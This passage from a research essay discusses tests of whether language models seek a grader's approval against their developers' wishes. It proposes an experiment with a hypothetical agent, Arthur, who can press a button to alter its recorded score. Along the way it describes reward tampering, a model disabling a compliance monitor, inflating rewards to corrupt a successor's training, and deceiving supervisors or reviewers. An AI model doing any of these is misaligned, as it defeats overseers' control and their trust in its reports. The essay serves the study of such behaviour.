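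Another limitation is that most settings used only one fine-tuned copy for each direction. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates stayed between 82 and 86 per cent. The narrow range is reassuring, but any two of the five document sets shared more than 80 per cent of their contents, so the test probably understates the variation.

The method is better at revealing reward-seeking than at ruling it out, because a small gap is difficult to interpret. The model might not care about the grader, or it might have failed to connect the documents with the task. The team had to adjust its documents and training extensively before the method worked, and the models recalled the documents less reliably in complicated settings. Future models may also notice that somebody has changed their beliefs and hide how they would otherwise have behaved.

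Even so, the o3 result is the best evidence so far that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model follow its grader against its developers' wishes, though it comes from one training run of one family of models. Højmark and colleagues recommend measuring the gap throughout training, since a sudden rise could warn developers that the grader is rewarding something they don't want. They have not yet shown that this method can detect reward hacking.

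### How close this comes to the two concepts of approval

The method distinguishes a grader from users or developers, whereas the two concepts of approval distinguish an opinion from a record that the agent may have altered. The two distinctions overlap, because a model that seeks recorded approval should respond to what the grader rewards. But the grader in the documents has an ordinary preference, such as liking comprehensions, and the model can satisfy it by writing comprehensions, without interfering with the evaluation.

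Suppose that Hugh is the grader and a company executive is the opposing authority. If Arthur learns that Hugh likes comprehensions, it will write them whether it seeks Hugh's intended approval or recorded approval. The gap in Hugh's favour is large in both cases, although Arthur would press the button only if it sought recorded approval.

The promise-breaking test comes closer because the model deceives the supervisor. But it does so to get access to a tool, and as far as the model knows, the grader really does reward the result. The deception doesn't change the score the grader would give a completed task. An agent that would lie to a supervisor for a good score might or might not also be willing to edit the score.

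Some of the ten added tests gave the model a chance to interfere with oversight. In one, it could disable a compliance monitor by editing the monitor's settings. In another, it could give inflated rewards to failed work, corrupting its successor's training. The researchers used these tests only to measure programming style and didn't count the sabotage. Counting it would be a natural next step, but the documents would have to be about interference instead of quotation marks.

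### What a direct test would need

A direct test would keep Hugh's opinion the same and change only whether interference works. One copy of Arthur could learn from documents that pressing the button permanently raises the recorded score. The other could learn that an automatic system restores the original score before anyone uses it. In both sets of documents, Hugh would clearly disapprove of the press. The measure would be

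interference gap = R(press; altered score stands) − R(press; original score restored)

For an Arthur that seeks recorded approval, pressing beats honest work only if the altered score stands. Hugh's opinion of the press is the same either way, so three kinds of Arthur should behave differently:

| What drives Arthur | Altered score stands | Original score restored |
|---|---|---|
| Intended approval | Works | Works |
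| Recorded approval | Presses the button | Works |
| A habit of pressing | Presses the button | Presses the button |

The test would have to report both rates as well as the gap between them, because habit and intended approval both give a gap of zero, and a developer would want to know about the habit too.

The chance of getting caught must be the same for both copies. If restoring the score also alerted Hugh, an Arthur that seeks recorded approval might avoid the button for fear of punishment. The documents could describe a system that corrects every score automatically without recording who changed it. They would also have to make Hugh's disapproval equally clear in both cases. Otherwise, Arthur might infer from the lack of any correction that Hugh doesn't mind, which would be belief transfer again.

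The documents must also specify which record matters. If the button changed only the number in the log, the test could miss an Arthur that wants the reward used in training.

The 2024 reward-tampering experiment that Anthropic described measured how often a model edited its own reward code, but didn't compare copies with different beliefs about whether the edit would count. AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), an interview with one of the researchers, discusses whether the task was a valid test. If the reward file is obviously artificial, a model may edit it to play along with the scenario, or leave it alone because it suspects a trap.

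Tampering was so rare in those trials that a direct test would also have to be large. If Arthur pressed the button once per 1,000 runs on average, a test with 300 runs would have only a 26 per cent chance of including a press. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 3,000 runs, and measuring a difference between the two copies would take many more.

Developers would need further versions of the test for interference that acts on Hugh instead of the stored number. One copy of Arthur might learn that a misleading summary usually sways its reviewers, while the other learns that its reviewers always rely on the original files. This changes what deception can achieve without changing Hugh's informed opinion. Such a test is much harder to design for flattery or slow changes in Hugh's values, because developers first have to decide which changes in his opinion would be legitimate.
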